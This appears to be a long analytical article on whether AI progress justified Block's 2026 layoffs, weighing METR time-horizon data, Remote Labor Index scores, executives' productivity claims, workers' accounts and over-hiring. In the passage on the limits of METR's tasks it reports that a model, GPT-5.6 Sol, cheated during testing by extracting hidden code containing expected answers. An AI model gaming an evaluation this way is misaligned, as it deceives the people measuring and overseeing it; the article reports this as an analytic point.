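Nobody could tell the two patterns apart for the first four months. The faster pattern also couldn't continue for long. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the agent's limit would pass any number before the end of month eight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI progress must eventually run into computational and physical limits.

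Dorsey may have meant only that the tools were improving quickly. But he was writing to investors, for whom "compounding" has an exact meaning. The stronger claim, that the pace itself is rising, also helps his argument, because it would mean that a company that waits a few months falls further behind than it expects.

### What changed in December 2025?

Dorsey told analysts and WIRED that in December 2025 the models became "an order of magnitude" more capable, which usually means about ten times. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Jack Dorsey*, he said that models had been good at prototypes and new projects, and that December they began to understand large, old code bases like Block's. He added that the agent software around the models became "very mature, just in that month".

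Burleigh gives Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 as examples of what Block's leaders tried over the holidays, but both came out in early February 2026. In December they could have used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both released in November, or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December.

Dorsey probably combined two memories. Block planned the cut in under three weeks, starting at about the time the two newer models came out, so the models could have influenced the decision even though they played no part in the holiday experiments. He also got another date wrong in the interview, saying AI coding agents arrived in 2024 before correcting himself to 2025.

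Despite this mistake, Block's leaders may still have seen a real change, because a tool can suddenly become useful while improving at a steady rate. Suppose repairing an old payment system takes 100 steps, and one wrong step spoils the job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such repairs. At 99.5% it will finish 61%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. An engineer who tried the agent in September and again in January could reasonably conclude that something dramatic had happened in between.

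Dorsey's experience is decent evidence that AI tools had become good enough for Block's code, but weak evidence about how fast they were improving. He said he spent three hours every morning in 2025 pushing the tools to do things he thought they couldn't, and that they surprised him every day. Anyone who practises that much gets better at using the tools, so it is hard to separate the tools' progress from his own.

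### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running record of how long a task each model can manage, using about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, and it estimates the length of the rest. It then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

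p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

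AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January podcast interview with a METR researcher, gave Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. METR added Opus 4.6 to its record on 20 February, six days before Dorsey's letters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a first estimate of about 14.5 hours, which METR lowered to about 12 in March after correcting a statistical mistake. The corrected estimate is roughly 2.5 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. That increase is well short of tenfold, but faster than the trend up to then.

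From 2019, horizons had doubled about every seven months. Metavert reports that for models since 2023, METR's data now give a doubling time of about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many different tests on one scale and found a similar change. From April 2024, progress was about 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling the study required to count as an acceleration.

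Both sets of results fit a single acceleration followed by steady exponential growth at the new rate. METR also found that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising. That comparison ends before the release of the models that impressed Dorsey, so it can't rule out a second acceleration at the end of 2025.

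The evidence from Opus 4.6 that progress sped up depends heavily on a few tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated its results without the publicly available tasks, most models' time horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Compared with the published figure for Opus 4.5, this changes the implied doubling time from under two months to over four, which is close to the existing trend. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems, which Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained the model on. The 2025 trend also depends on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models were that year.

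Results from later models can't settle the question because METR's tasks are too short to measure those models reliably. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. METR didn't consider either number a robust measurement.

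### Can agents do paid office work?

Block also employs designers, marketers and analysts, whose work METR's tasks mostly leave out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a broader range of jobs, using 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers, including product designs, architectural plans, videos and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

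The best agent in the original study scored 2.5%. The two later results below come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the index.

| Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best in the original study | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The top score rose about sixfold between October and July, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Most of that rise came after Opus 4.6, which could mean progress was accelerating, but the early scores reflect too few successes for us to tell much about the pace. On 240 projects, a score of 2.5% is six successes and 4.17% is ten.

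The index shows no tenfold leap around December either. GPT-5.2, released that month, scored 2.5%, the same as the best agent in October. When Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team could do more, the best agent could complete about one in 25 of these projects. By July, the best agent could complete about one in six, so most of the improvement came after he made the cuts. He was right to expect rapid progress, but on this evidence he based the cuts partly on a forecast.

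Some of the gain also came from running the agents under better conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. This partly supports Dorsey, who was writing about tools and not only the models inside them, but it makes the scores harder to compare over time. Scores also can't keep doubling for long, because two more doublings would take a score of 15.8% to about 63%, and a third would take it past 100%.

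Neither test measures how well an agent works on a company's existing code, the ability Dorsey said had changed in December. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent can do them without knowing a company's systems. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the programming for the parts of an app that customers never see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. An agent could have become much better at working on Block's old code without scoring much higher on either test.

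### Why nobody can check a weekly claim

If horizons double every 129 days, they grow by about 3.8% a week. At the older doubling time of seven months, they grew by about 2.3% a week. To show that the tools were compounding faster every week, someone would have to measure growth of, say, 3.8% one week, 3.9% the next and 4% the week after. METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two in either direction, which would hide many months of such changes. Testing one model takes METR at least a week or two.

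Models improve in steps, too. A developer releases a new one every couple of months, and between releases an engineer is often using the same model as the week before. The software around it may improve in the meantime, but the tests don't track those updates separately. Block's own weekly count of hours saved by goose couldn't show how fast the tools were improving, because it also rises when more employees use goose.

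### From test scores to numbers of employees

Dorsey couldn't have worked out how many people Block needed from a measure of the tools alone, even a perfect one. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee already knows the company's systems and would often be quicker. METR's tasks also have clear answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and less definite goals, and METR found that agents did worse as tasks became messier.

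METR's 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6 is the length of task it estimates the model can complete half the time. For an 80% success rate, the estimate is only a little over an hour. Block moves other people's money, so much of its work requires a far higher success rate than that, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to estimate a horizon for 99%.

Agents' failures take up staff time because someone has to find them. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours and an agent gets it right on half its attempts. If the employee spends two hours checking each result and redoes the failed ones by hand, the average is six hours per task. The agent has done half the tasks but saved only a quarter of the time. If checking takes four hours, the agent saves no time.

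Checking can be difficult even for another AI system. In one project on the index, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It submitted a convincing picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to see whether it could replace human evaluators. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%.

The Center also found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. An employer therefore can't assume that AI can do every company task shorter than its time horizon on programming tests, or cut jobs on that basis.

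Dorsey told Sequoia Capital that AI tools would build about 80% of what Block needed, and that the last 20% would depend on its employees' creativity, taste and judgement. That 20% could still take up most of their working day.

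## What evidence did Block give that AI could replace the lost staff?

Most of Block's evidence came from Amrita Ahuja, its finance and operations chief. Her main figure was a rise of more than 40% in the code each engineer shipped. She also gave a figure for automated customer service and a few examples of work that AI had sped up. This evidence makes a reasonable case that Block needed fewer engineers, but it doesn't show that the whole company could manage with 41% fewer people. Block's leaders chose that size by asking how few people they could run the company with, not by measuring what AI could do.

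### What Ahuja told investors

The shareholder letter makes only a general claim, that Block saw a chance to move faster with smaller teams "using AI to automate more work". Ahuja gave more detail in her prepared remarks for that afternoon's call with analysts, which Block published. She said small teams had used AI coding agents to finish, in a fraction of the time, engineering work that would once have taken weeks. She also said "production code shipped per engineer" had risen by more than 40% since September. Production code is the code that runs the live service, not drafts or experiments.

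She was more cautious than Dorsey about the rest of the company. She said some automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out" while others were "earlier in their maturity", and that the long-term effect would depend on "thoughtful implementation at scale". She didn't say which projects were which, so analysts couldn't tell how many of the lost jobs consisted of work Block had already automated rather than work it hoped to automate later.

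Her most striking example came the following week, at a Morgan Stanley technology conference. Block had built a risk model for a "buy now, pay later" product like Afterpay's, which estimates how likely each customer is to miss payments and helps the lender decide whom to lend to and how much. According to Block's account of the talk (Block, 2026), the work took two days instead of a quarter. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that results like this convinced Block's leaders that smaller teams could handle "really meaningful bodies of work".

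Two days instead of about 90 is about 45 times as fast, but the saving in labour may have been much smaller. A project that lasts a quarter usually includes waiting for data, other teams and approval. Ahuja's published remarks don't make clear how many people built the model, or whether the two days included testing and approval. Building a model faster also doesn't show that it is accurate, which a lender learns only when repayments fall due. Companies also tend to pick their best examples to show investors.

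Others also repeated the 40% figure as a broader claim. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026), a digest of the same talk, gives it as "a 40% increase in developer productivity". Productivity depends on how useful the code is, which Ahuja's measure doesn't capture.

The digest also records that Block released more Square products in the last quarter of 2025 than in all of 2024. That fits her claim of faster development, but a minor feature counts as much as a new till in a simple tally, and Block had more than 10,000 employees at the time.

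### How many engineers does a 40% rise replace?

If each engineer ships 1.4 times as much code, Block needs about 71% of its engineers (1 ÷ 1.4) to ship the same amount as before, and could do without the other 29%.

Shrinking from 10,000 people to 6,000 requires more than that. To keep output level, each remaining person has to do 67% more work than before (10,000 ÷ 6,000 = 1.67). But Block was forecasting 18% growth in gross profit for 2026. If the work grew at the same rate, each person would have to do about twice as much as in 2025. It would probably grow more slowly, because a company can earn more when customers borrow more through the same app.

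Most of Block's employees weren't engineers, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The company had about 3,000 engineers in 2025, and 29% of them is roughly 860 people, equal to a fifth of the jobs it cut. Even if Block had dismissed every engineer, about 1,200 of the lost jobs would have been in other kinds of work. The actual number must be far higher, since Block kept many of its engineers.

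The 29% also rests on the assumption that shipping code is all engineers do. They also plan projects, check each other's work, answer colleagues' questions and respond to outages at night. Suppose these duties take half of their time, AI doesn't speed them up, and the total amount of this work stays the same however many engineers there are. Of every 100 engineers, the equivalent of 50 would then be writing code. After a 40% gain, 36 could write the same amount, but Block would still need the other 50, for a total of 86.

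| | People needed for every 100 before | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, if shipping code is the whole job | 71 | 29% |
| Engineers, if it is half the job and AI doesn't help with the rest | 86 | 14% |
| Block as a whole after the cut | 59 | 41% |

The middle row may be too pessimistic, because AI had begun to help with some of those other duties. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported in May that an internal agent called Builderbot had reviewed more than 90% of requests to change production code in early April. If its reviews are reliable, engineers can spend less time reviewing code.

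More code also doesn't necessarily mean more value. An engineer who fixes a fault by deleting 200 lines may do more for customers than one who adds 2,000, and AI agents can easily produce long programs. Ahuja didn't say on the call whether Block was counting lines, finished changes or something else. In those months, Block was also requiring its staff to use AI, and many of them feared for their jobs, so some of the increase may have come from longer hours or a wish to look busy.

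The trend is more favourable to Block than the single figure. Output per engineer had risen by 40% in about five months. If it had kept rising at that pace, it would have passed the required 67% by about May, before Block expected to complete the cuts. Dorsey could reasonably have sized the company for what the tools would be able to do by summer.

A later figure suggests he was right to expect further gains in engineering. On Block's May earnings call, as transcribed by VectorShift, the company said production code changes per engineer had increased more than 2.5 times between January and April. If two fifths of the engineers had left by April, the rest would still have been making 50% more changes in total than the full team had in January.

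The loss of less productive engineers can explain only a small part of the rise. If those who left had each made half as many changes as those who stayed, the average would have gone up by 25%. A more serious weakness is that Block was now counting changes, and an engineer can submit the same work as one change or as five. Agents make it easier to submit many small changes. The May figure therefore can't be read as a simple continuation of the earlier 40%, and it came too late to have been a reason for the cut.

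### What about everyone else?

More than 7,000 of Block's employees did other work. Of that work, Ahuja gave an automation figure only for customer service. Quartr's digest of her March talk reports that Block had automated 75% of Cash App's customer service interactions and planned to extend this to Square. Cash App's chatbot, Cashbot, uses language models to understand and answer questions. Cash App (2025) announced in July 2025 that Cashbot was getting better at resolving enquiries without a human.

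Automating 75% of enquiries usually removes less than 75% of the work, because the easy ones tend to be automated first. If 75 of every 100 enquiries would take a person four minutes each and the other 25 would take twenty, the easy ones add up to 300 minutes and the hard ones to 500. A chatbot that handles every easy enquiry would save 300 of those 800 minutes, or just under 40%.

Cashbot had been answering customers for about a year by the time of the cut, so Block may already have reduced its support staff or avoided hiring more. If so, the headcount of 10,205 already reflected those savings, and they can't justify further cuts. Square's customer service had not yet been automated, so any cuts there would have depended on a forecast.

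For the remaining departments, Block offered examples without measurements. Ahuja said finance, legal and design teams were automating tasks with goose, Block's AI agent. Dorsey said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that employees had presented slides or documents in meetings two months earlier, but now they all brought working prototypes, which they could alter during the discussion. He said a prototype that once took a long time to build could now take an hour.

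This is an advantage for a company that wants to test many ideas. But it saves less labour than it seems to, because a prototype may run on invented data and doesn't have to work for millions of customers. Someone still has to turn the chosen prototype into a dependable product. If prototypes are easy to make, employees may also make far more of them.

Block also said on the May call that people who weren't engineers made nearly 60% more production code changes in April than in January. A designer who can correct a button without waiting for an engineer saves time for both of them. But Block didn't give the starting number, so the total may still be tiny. The figure also doesn't show that a legal or marketing department can do its own work with fewer people.

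Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term. So AI wasn't going to take over everything the departing staff had done, at least at first, and some of it would pass to their colleagues, who would have better tools.

### How did Block decide how many people to keep?

After the holidays, Dorsey asked his leadership team whether they would build Block the same way if they were starting with the latest tools. By his account, everyone said no. That led to the three-week exercise to find the smallest staff that could run the service, satisfy regulators and deliver the growth promised to Wall Street. Roelof Botha, the Block director from Sequoia, said on the podcast that the board met several times in quick succession and that parts of the plan changed after managers and directors commented on it.

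Ahuja told Estrada that nobody had set a percentage from above. Leaders across the company built their plans "from the ground up", in Estrada's words, around three principles: keeping Block's platforms reliable, maintaining its compliance and risk controls, and delivering the products it had planned for growth.

Owen Jennings, who leads the business side, gave a similar account in an interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The blogger Ernest Chiang summarised the interview in *面對與 AI 共存* ("Facing Coexistence with AI"). Jennings said Block hadn't picked a target headcount and cut staff to reach it. He said its highest priority was to avoid any interruption for customers, and that it kept the compliance team almost whole.

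The three executives' accounts agree on the main points. They describe the same limits, and a company can reach a total by adding up what each department needs, without first choosing a percentage. But Ahuja's denial does not rule out a financial target, and Dorsey's growth commitments to Wall Street were one of the limits.

The two descriptions are harder to reconcile on who took part. Dorsey said he kept the group "very, very tight", which doesn't sound like planning from the ground up. Both could be true if a few executives each drew up a plan for their own area. But those executives couldn't have asked most team managers how much work the tools were saving without revealing the plan, so the people who knew most about the tools' everyday use probably had little say.

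The accounts also differ on timing. Ahuja called the cut the result of "a two-year journey". In Chiang's summary, Jennings refers to discussions lasting the whole first quarter, although Block announced the cut only eight weeks into that quarter. Ahuja and Jennings were most likely describing different things. Block had spent about two years reorganising and adopting AI, its leaders talked about the company's future after the holidays, and the plan for the cut took under three weeks.

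Even if the accounts are consistent, the method doesn't show how many jobs AI could replace. Long before AI agents existed, a company could have asked how few people it needed to keep its service running. The answer would nearly always have been lower than its headcount, because few companies employ only the bare minimum. Block's number therefore combines at least three things: work the tools could do, work the company was willing to drop, and spare staff it may have had anyway. To separate them, Block's leaders would have had to calculate the minimum both with and without the new tools. None of the three executives mentioned doing so in these accounts.

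This also weakens a claim Block made at another investor conference in March. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Wolfe FinTech Forum summary* (2026) attributes the cut to "AI-enabled efficiency rather than cost-cutting", but a single minimum number can't show which of the two was the reason.

Protecting some teams also meant deeper cuts for others. If Block had exempted 1,000 people in compliance and similar work, for example, it would have had to cut about 46% of everyone else to reach 6,000 employees. The evidence that AI could replace staff is weakest for many of the jobs outside those protected teams.

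### What did workers say the tools could do?

Current and former employees gave the Guardian a less optimistic account in March. One estimated that 95% of AI-driven code changes still needed human edits. Workers also described errors by the customer support chatbots and limits on what AI could do in regulated work.

The 95% estimate and Ahuja's 40% could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a change used to take an engineer seven hours. Now an agent writes a draft in minutes, and the engineer spends five hours checking and correcting it. The engineer ships 40% more code, even though every change still needs human edits.

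The estimate does rule out the idea that agents could take over from engineers and work unsupervised. Someone who understands the system has to recognise what is wrong with an agent's draft, and dismissing too many of those people would slow down the remaining engineers. But if five engineers with agents can do the work of seven, an employer with a fixed amount of work can still dismiss two, even though AI hasn't fully replaced anyone.

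Block's own later figures also show how much people were still involved. In May, SiliconANGLE reported that Builderbot was making 15% of production code changes "nearly autonomously". An engineer was presumably still writing the code or closely directing an agent for the other 85%. Block's figure isn't directly comparable with the employee's estimate, because Block counted a share of all changes and the employee estimated a share of AI-driven changes.

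The chatbot errors don't contradict Block's 75% figure either. Cash App has 59 million active accounts, so a chatbot that is usually right can still give many wrong answers. If it handled a million conversations and got 2% wrong, 20,000 customers would receive bad information, some of them about missing money. These errors may not show up in the count of automated interactions. Depending on how Block defines a success, the figures may even count a customer who gives up in frustration as one, because that conversation also ends without reaching a member of staff.

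The workers' evidence has limits. Only a few spoke, all anonymously, and those who had lost their jobs had reason to be angry. Each could see only part of the company. The 95% figure was one person's estimate, and it may partly reflect experience with older models, since the tools were improving quickly that winter. But these workers had used the tools on Block's real systems, and those still employed there were taking a risk by talking to a newspaper.

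Block has much better information, but it chose which parts to publish. Its executives needed to defend the job cuts they had just made, and its share price had jumped after the announcement. Ahuja's 40% figure still deserves some trust, because she gave it to investors as a fact about the past, and a company that misleads investors about its record can face lawsuits. But the figure could be accurate and still not show whether AI could replace the lost staff.

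Ahuja answered sceptics by telling Estrada to "look at the data", meaning the rise in gross profit per employee, which doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Later in March, at an event for finance chiefs, she said Block had built enough uses for AI to be confident in its decision, according to Observer's *Block CFO Amrita Ahuja Defends Jack Dorsey’s A.I.-Driven Layoffs*. Neither answer deals with the workers' specific complaints, which Block could have addressed by publishing how often engineers accepted AI-written code unchanged, how often that code later failed, and how many customers came back with the same problem after talking to the chatbot.

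Block kept nearly all of its compliance staff, which suggests that management largely agreed with the workers about regulated work. American lenders, for example, must give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit, so someone at the company has to be able to explain what a risk model did, even if an agent built it in two days.

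## Was the cut really about over-hiring or money?

Both explanations are partly right. Block had hired too many people, as Dorsey admitted within hours of the announcement, and it had been shrinking for two years before he gave AI as the reason. The cut let Block promise investors about $500 million more profit for 2026 than it had forecast three months earlier. But over-hiring alone doesn't explain why Block cut about four times as fast as before, and wanting higher profits doesn't explain why its leaders thought the company could keep growing with 6,000 people.

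Some critics accused Dorsey of "AI washing", which means naming AI as the reason for a decision that managers made mainly for other reasons.

### How much did Block over-hire?

Will Slaughter, a critic on X, wrote that Block had more than tripled its staff from 3,900 to 12,500 between December 2019 and December 2022. VentureBeat quoted his conclusion that Dorsey was undoing "less than half an insane COVID overhiring binge". Slaughter's numbers are close to the official ones. Square (2020), as the company was then called, reported 3,835 full-time employees at the end of 2019, and Block reported 12,428 three years later. Headcount peaked a year later at 12,985, according to Block (2024).

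| End of year | Full-time employees | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | |
| 2021 | about 8,500 | |
| 2022 | 12,428 | +46% |
| 2023 | 12,985 | +4% |
| 2024 | 11,372 | −12% |
| 2025 | 10,205 | −10% |
| After the February cut | just under 6,000 | −41% |

Block itself hired most of the 8,600 people who joined between 2019 and 2022. It had added about 4,700 of them before it completed its purchase of Afterpay in January 2022, according to the estimate for 2021, which comes from the 46% growth rate that Block gave for 2022. *Block & Tackle*, by the technology writer and investor Om Malik, attributed a big chunk of the growth to that purchase.

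Slaughter was right that a cut of about 4,200 jobs reverses slightly less than half of that growth, but that cut and the earlier reductions together reverse about three quarters of it.

Block began to correct its over-hiring long before it cited AI. In November 2023 it announced an "absolute cap" of 12,000 employees, about 1,000 fewer than it had. It planned to reach the cap by managing performance, merging teams that did the same work, and taking on less. These are ordinary remedies for over-hiring, and none requires AI. Block then laid off staff in January 2024, March 2025 and early February 2026. In July 2024 Dorsey announced the functional organisation, which he said would improve "collaboration, craft and flexibility" (Hays, 2024, *Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg*). That autumn Block dismissed scores of people at TIDAL, including everyone in product management and product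 marketing. Fortune reported that Dorsey told the remaining staff to "build like a startup again".

By the end of 2025, Block had 21% fewer employees than at its peak.

*The Decoder*, a site that covers AI, based its accusation of partial AI washing in *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* on the headcount cap and the duplicate teams, which it said both came before the company's push to use AI. The entrepreneur Marcelo Lima, whom VentureBeat also quoted, pointed to Twitter, Dorsey's former company. By Lima's account, Elon Musk dismissed 80% of Twitter's staff within five months of buying it, before today's AI coding tools existed, and the product improved. Many users would dispute that the product improved, but Twitter did keep running, so a technology company can survive a deeper cut than Block's without AI.

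### Was Block less efficient than its competitors?

Malik also compared Block with two other payments companies. In 2025 Block earned about $167,000 of operating income per employee, while PayPal earned $269,000 and Adyen $281,000. He blamed a lack of discipline and noted that Block spent $68.1 million on a company-wide party in September 2025, five months before the cut.

The comparison is useful but rough, because the three companies do different work. Block lends heavily to consumers, and losses on loans and payments made up over a fifth of its operating expenses in the fourth quarter. Those losses reduce operating income per employee no matter how well Block manages its staff.

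But if the whole gap came from surplus employees who each cost Block $250,000 a year, every dismissal would raise profit and reduce the number of employees it is divided among. Block would have had to dismiss about 2,000 people to match PayPal, or about 2,200 to match Adyen. On these generous assumptions, inefficiency would account for about half of the jobs Block cut.

Malik's other calculation is less reliable. He wrote that Block's forecast required each remaining employee to produce 2.6 times as much as in 2025. That number matches the forecast rise in adjusted operating income per employee, a measure of profit. Profit per employee rises when a company stops paying salaries, even if nobody produces more. Gross profit per employee, a closer measure of output, would have to double.

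### What did Dorsey say about AI in March 2025?

Critics can also quote the email Dorsey sent employees when Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025. In it, he said the company was not trying to hit a financial target, change its headcount cap or start "replacing folks with AI". The technology site TechCrunch obtained the email, and both NDTV's *Jack Dorsey's Fintech Firm Block Cuts Over 900 Jobs* (2025) and Payments Dive quoted the denial.

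Dorsey gave three other reasons. He was cutting 391 jobs in teams that no longer fitted the strategy, 460 people whose performance he considered too low, and 80 managers. He also closed 748 vacancies and moved another 193 managers into non-management jobs, to give Block fewer layers.

Dorsey already wanted a flatter company in his March 2025 staff note. He defended acting "all at once instead of over time", saying that Block was behind and that delay was unfair to employees. Eleven months later, in the February 2026 letters, he made similar arguments and added AI. This is good evidence that he wanted a smaller, flatter Block for reasons other than AI.

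But the email also gives Dorsey's account some support. Block had released goose two months earlier, and thousands of its employees were using it daily by April. Dorsey could have used AI as an excuse for layoffs then, but he explicitly declined to. His later change of explanation is consistent with both his claim that the tools became much better in December 2025 and the suspicion that, by 2026, AI had become a more attractive explanation to give investors.

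### How did Dorsey answer the charge of over-hiring?

In a reply to Slaughter on X, Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because he "incorrectly built 2 separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App. But he called this explanation incomplete. He said Block had corrected the mistake in mid-2024, and that critics were overlooking the complexity it had added through lending, banking and instalment payments. He also said that gross profit per person had stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 until 2024, that Block was now aiming for more than $2 million, and that it was more efficient than most companies.

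The claim that Block fixed the problem in mid-2024 is only partly convincing. Dorsey announced the new structure that July, and Block told shareholders the following February that it had made the change. But putting two engineering departments under one leader doesn't remove the surplus jobs. Someone has to find the overlapping teams and managers and decide which to keep, and Dorsey was still removing managers in March 2025. Some of the surplus could easily have lasted until 2026.

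Dorsey's point about complexity is reasonable. A company that starts lending needs people to assess risk, follow banking rules and deal with missed payments. He was offering the new businesses as a reason Block had needed more people. The Decoder misread him as saying they had added to the bloat.

His best argument is that gross profit per employee stayed flat at $500,000. It should have fallen if Block had hired thousands of people with nothing useful to do. At the 2019 rate, Block would have needed more than 20,000 people to earn its 2025 gross profit. Critics can answer that a software company should become more efficient as it grows, because it can serve a million more customers with much the same code. By that standard, five years without improvement is a sign of over-hiring.

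The change of pace is the strongest evidence that over-hiring doesn't fully explain the cut. Block's staff shrank by about 11% a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it would have reached 6,000 in the spring of 2030. Block had also said it would keep its cap on staff until the business had grown meaningfully faster than the company. Over those two years gross profit rose by about 38% while staff fell by 21%, so by that rule Block could have started to add staff again. Dorsey instead cut 41% at once, so something other than the earlier over-hiring must have persuaded him.

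### Did Dorsey do it for the share price?

Block's falling share price gave Dorsey a reason to cut jobs. The shares had fallen by more than 30% in 2025 by Block's investor day on 19 November, while the main stock indexes rose. Malik put the fall over five years at 72%. TSG's *Block's Stock Pops 9% on Gross Profit Forecast, 3-year Financial Outlook* noted that Block had just missed analysts' revenue estimates for the sixth time in a row. Bloomberg reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged.

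The market's response to the cut was dramatic, but reports of its size differ because they use prices from different times:

- On Thursday 26 February, the shares rose 5% to close at $54.53, before Block published its results.
- That evening they reached nearly $69, about 26% higher, according to Fortune (2026). This was in after-hours trading, when fewer people buy and sell and prices swing more easily.
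- On Friday, in regular trading, they rose almost 17%, as Fortune (2026) reported in a later article. That is a price of about $64.

Friday's share-price gain better reflects what investors thought once most of them could trade. It added more than $5 billion to Block's value and also enriched Dorsey, who owns a large stake.

The jump probably owed little to the fourth-quarter results. Analysts had expected adjusted earnings of $403 million and revenue of $6.25 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Mason. Block reported earnings of $402 million and matched the revenue forecast. Investors were more likely responding to the cut and the higher profit forecast that came with it.

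Investors didn't have to believe anything about AI to bid up the shares. In November Block had forecast adjusted earnings of $3.20 per share for 2026, and in February it forecast $3.66, 14% more. If investors kept paying the same price for each dollar of expected profit, the shares would have risen by about that much. Malik similarly wrote that the market was rewarding the cut, not Dorsey's account of AI.

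None of this proves that Dorsey acted for the sake of the share price. Executives can expect investors to welcome a decision they would have made anyway. Still, he told employees in March 2025 that he was not trying to hit a financial target, and he did not repeat that assurance in his February 2026 staff note. Block's promises to Wall Street had also helped determine the company's new size.

### What did the cut do to Block's forecast?

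Block had published its first forecast for 2026 at the investor day, 14 weeks before the announcement. Newsio (2025) reported the main figures, which can be set beside those in the shareholder letter:

| Forecast for 2026 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $11.98 billion | $12.20 billion | +2% |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.70 billion | $3.20 billion | +19% |
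| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.20 | $3.66 | +14% |
| "Rule of 40" total | about 39.5 | 44 | +4.5 points |

The last row supports the money explanation in a way that critics seem to have missed. Block had repeatedly promised to reach the Rule of 40 in 2026. Under the November forecast the total was 17 plus about 22.5, so even a slightly disappointing year would have broken that promise, whereas after the cut Block could fall somewhat short of its forecast and still keep it.

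The first row is awkward for Dorsey, who told shareholders that a much smaller team could "do more and do it better". Block raised its gross profit forecast by only $220 million, and about half of that came from a better end to 2025, which gave it a higher starting point. Block was essentially promising the same growth with far fewer people. The forecast may have been cautious, since Block called it "prudent", and new products can take more than a year to earn much.

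The forecast also shows that Block wasn't planning to keep all the savings as profit. Subtracting adjusted operating income from gross profit gives a rough total for its running costs, which were about $8.3 billion in 2025. In November Block expected them to reach about $9.3 billion in 2026. In February it expected about $9.0 billion, still more than in 2025 despite having 41% fewer people.

If each lost job had cost $250,000 a year and the savings covered eight months of 2026, Block would save about $700 million. It lowered its planned costs by less than $300 million, so the rest would have to go elsewhere. Block listed AI systems, marketing and lending among its planned investments, and some of the money may cover losses on a much larger volume of loans.

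The restructuring charges of $450 million to $500 million are about as large as the increase in the profit forecast. Adjusted operating income excludes them, so by that measure 2026 would look much better than Block had planned in November, while ordinary operating income might barely change. The real financial gain would come from 2027 onwards, when Block would have the lower wage bill without the charges.

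Block probably didn't make the cut because it urgently needed cash. It had $9.2 billion in cash and available credit at the end of 2025, and it had spent $790 million buying back its own shares in the fourth quarter. Ahuja told Estrada that Block was acting "from a position of strength". At its investor day, Block (2025) had told shareholders that it was one of only 24 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, with its combination of size, growth and profitability. Block could afford to keep its staff. If money was the motive, Block more likely cut jobs because it expected investors to reward the move than because it needed the savings.

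### Does gross profit per employee show that AI caused the improvement?

Ahuja told sceptics who suspected ordinary over-hiring to "look at the data". She said Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets would take it to about $2 million in 2026.

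Block's accounts give similar numbers:

| Year | Gross profit | Employees at year end | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $7.5 billion | 12,985 | $0.58 million |
| 2024 | $8.89 billion | 11,372 | $0.78 million |
| 2025 | $10.36 billion | 10,205 | $1.02 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | $12.20 billion | about 6,000 | $2.03 million |

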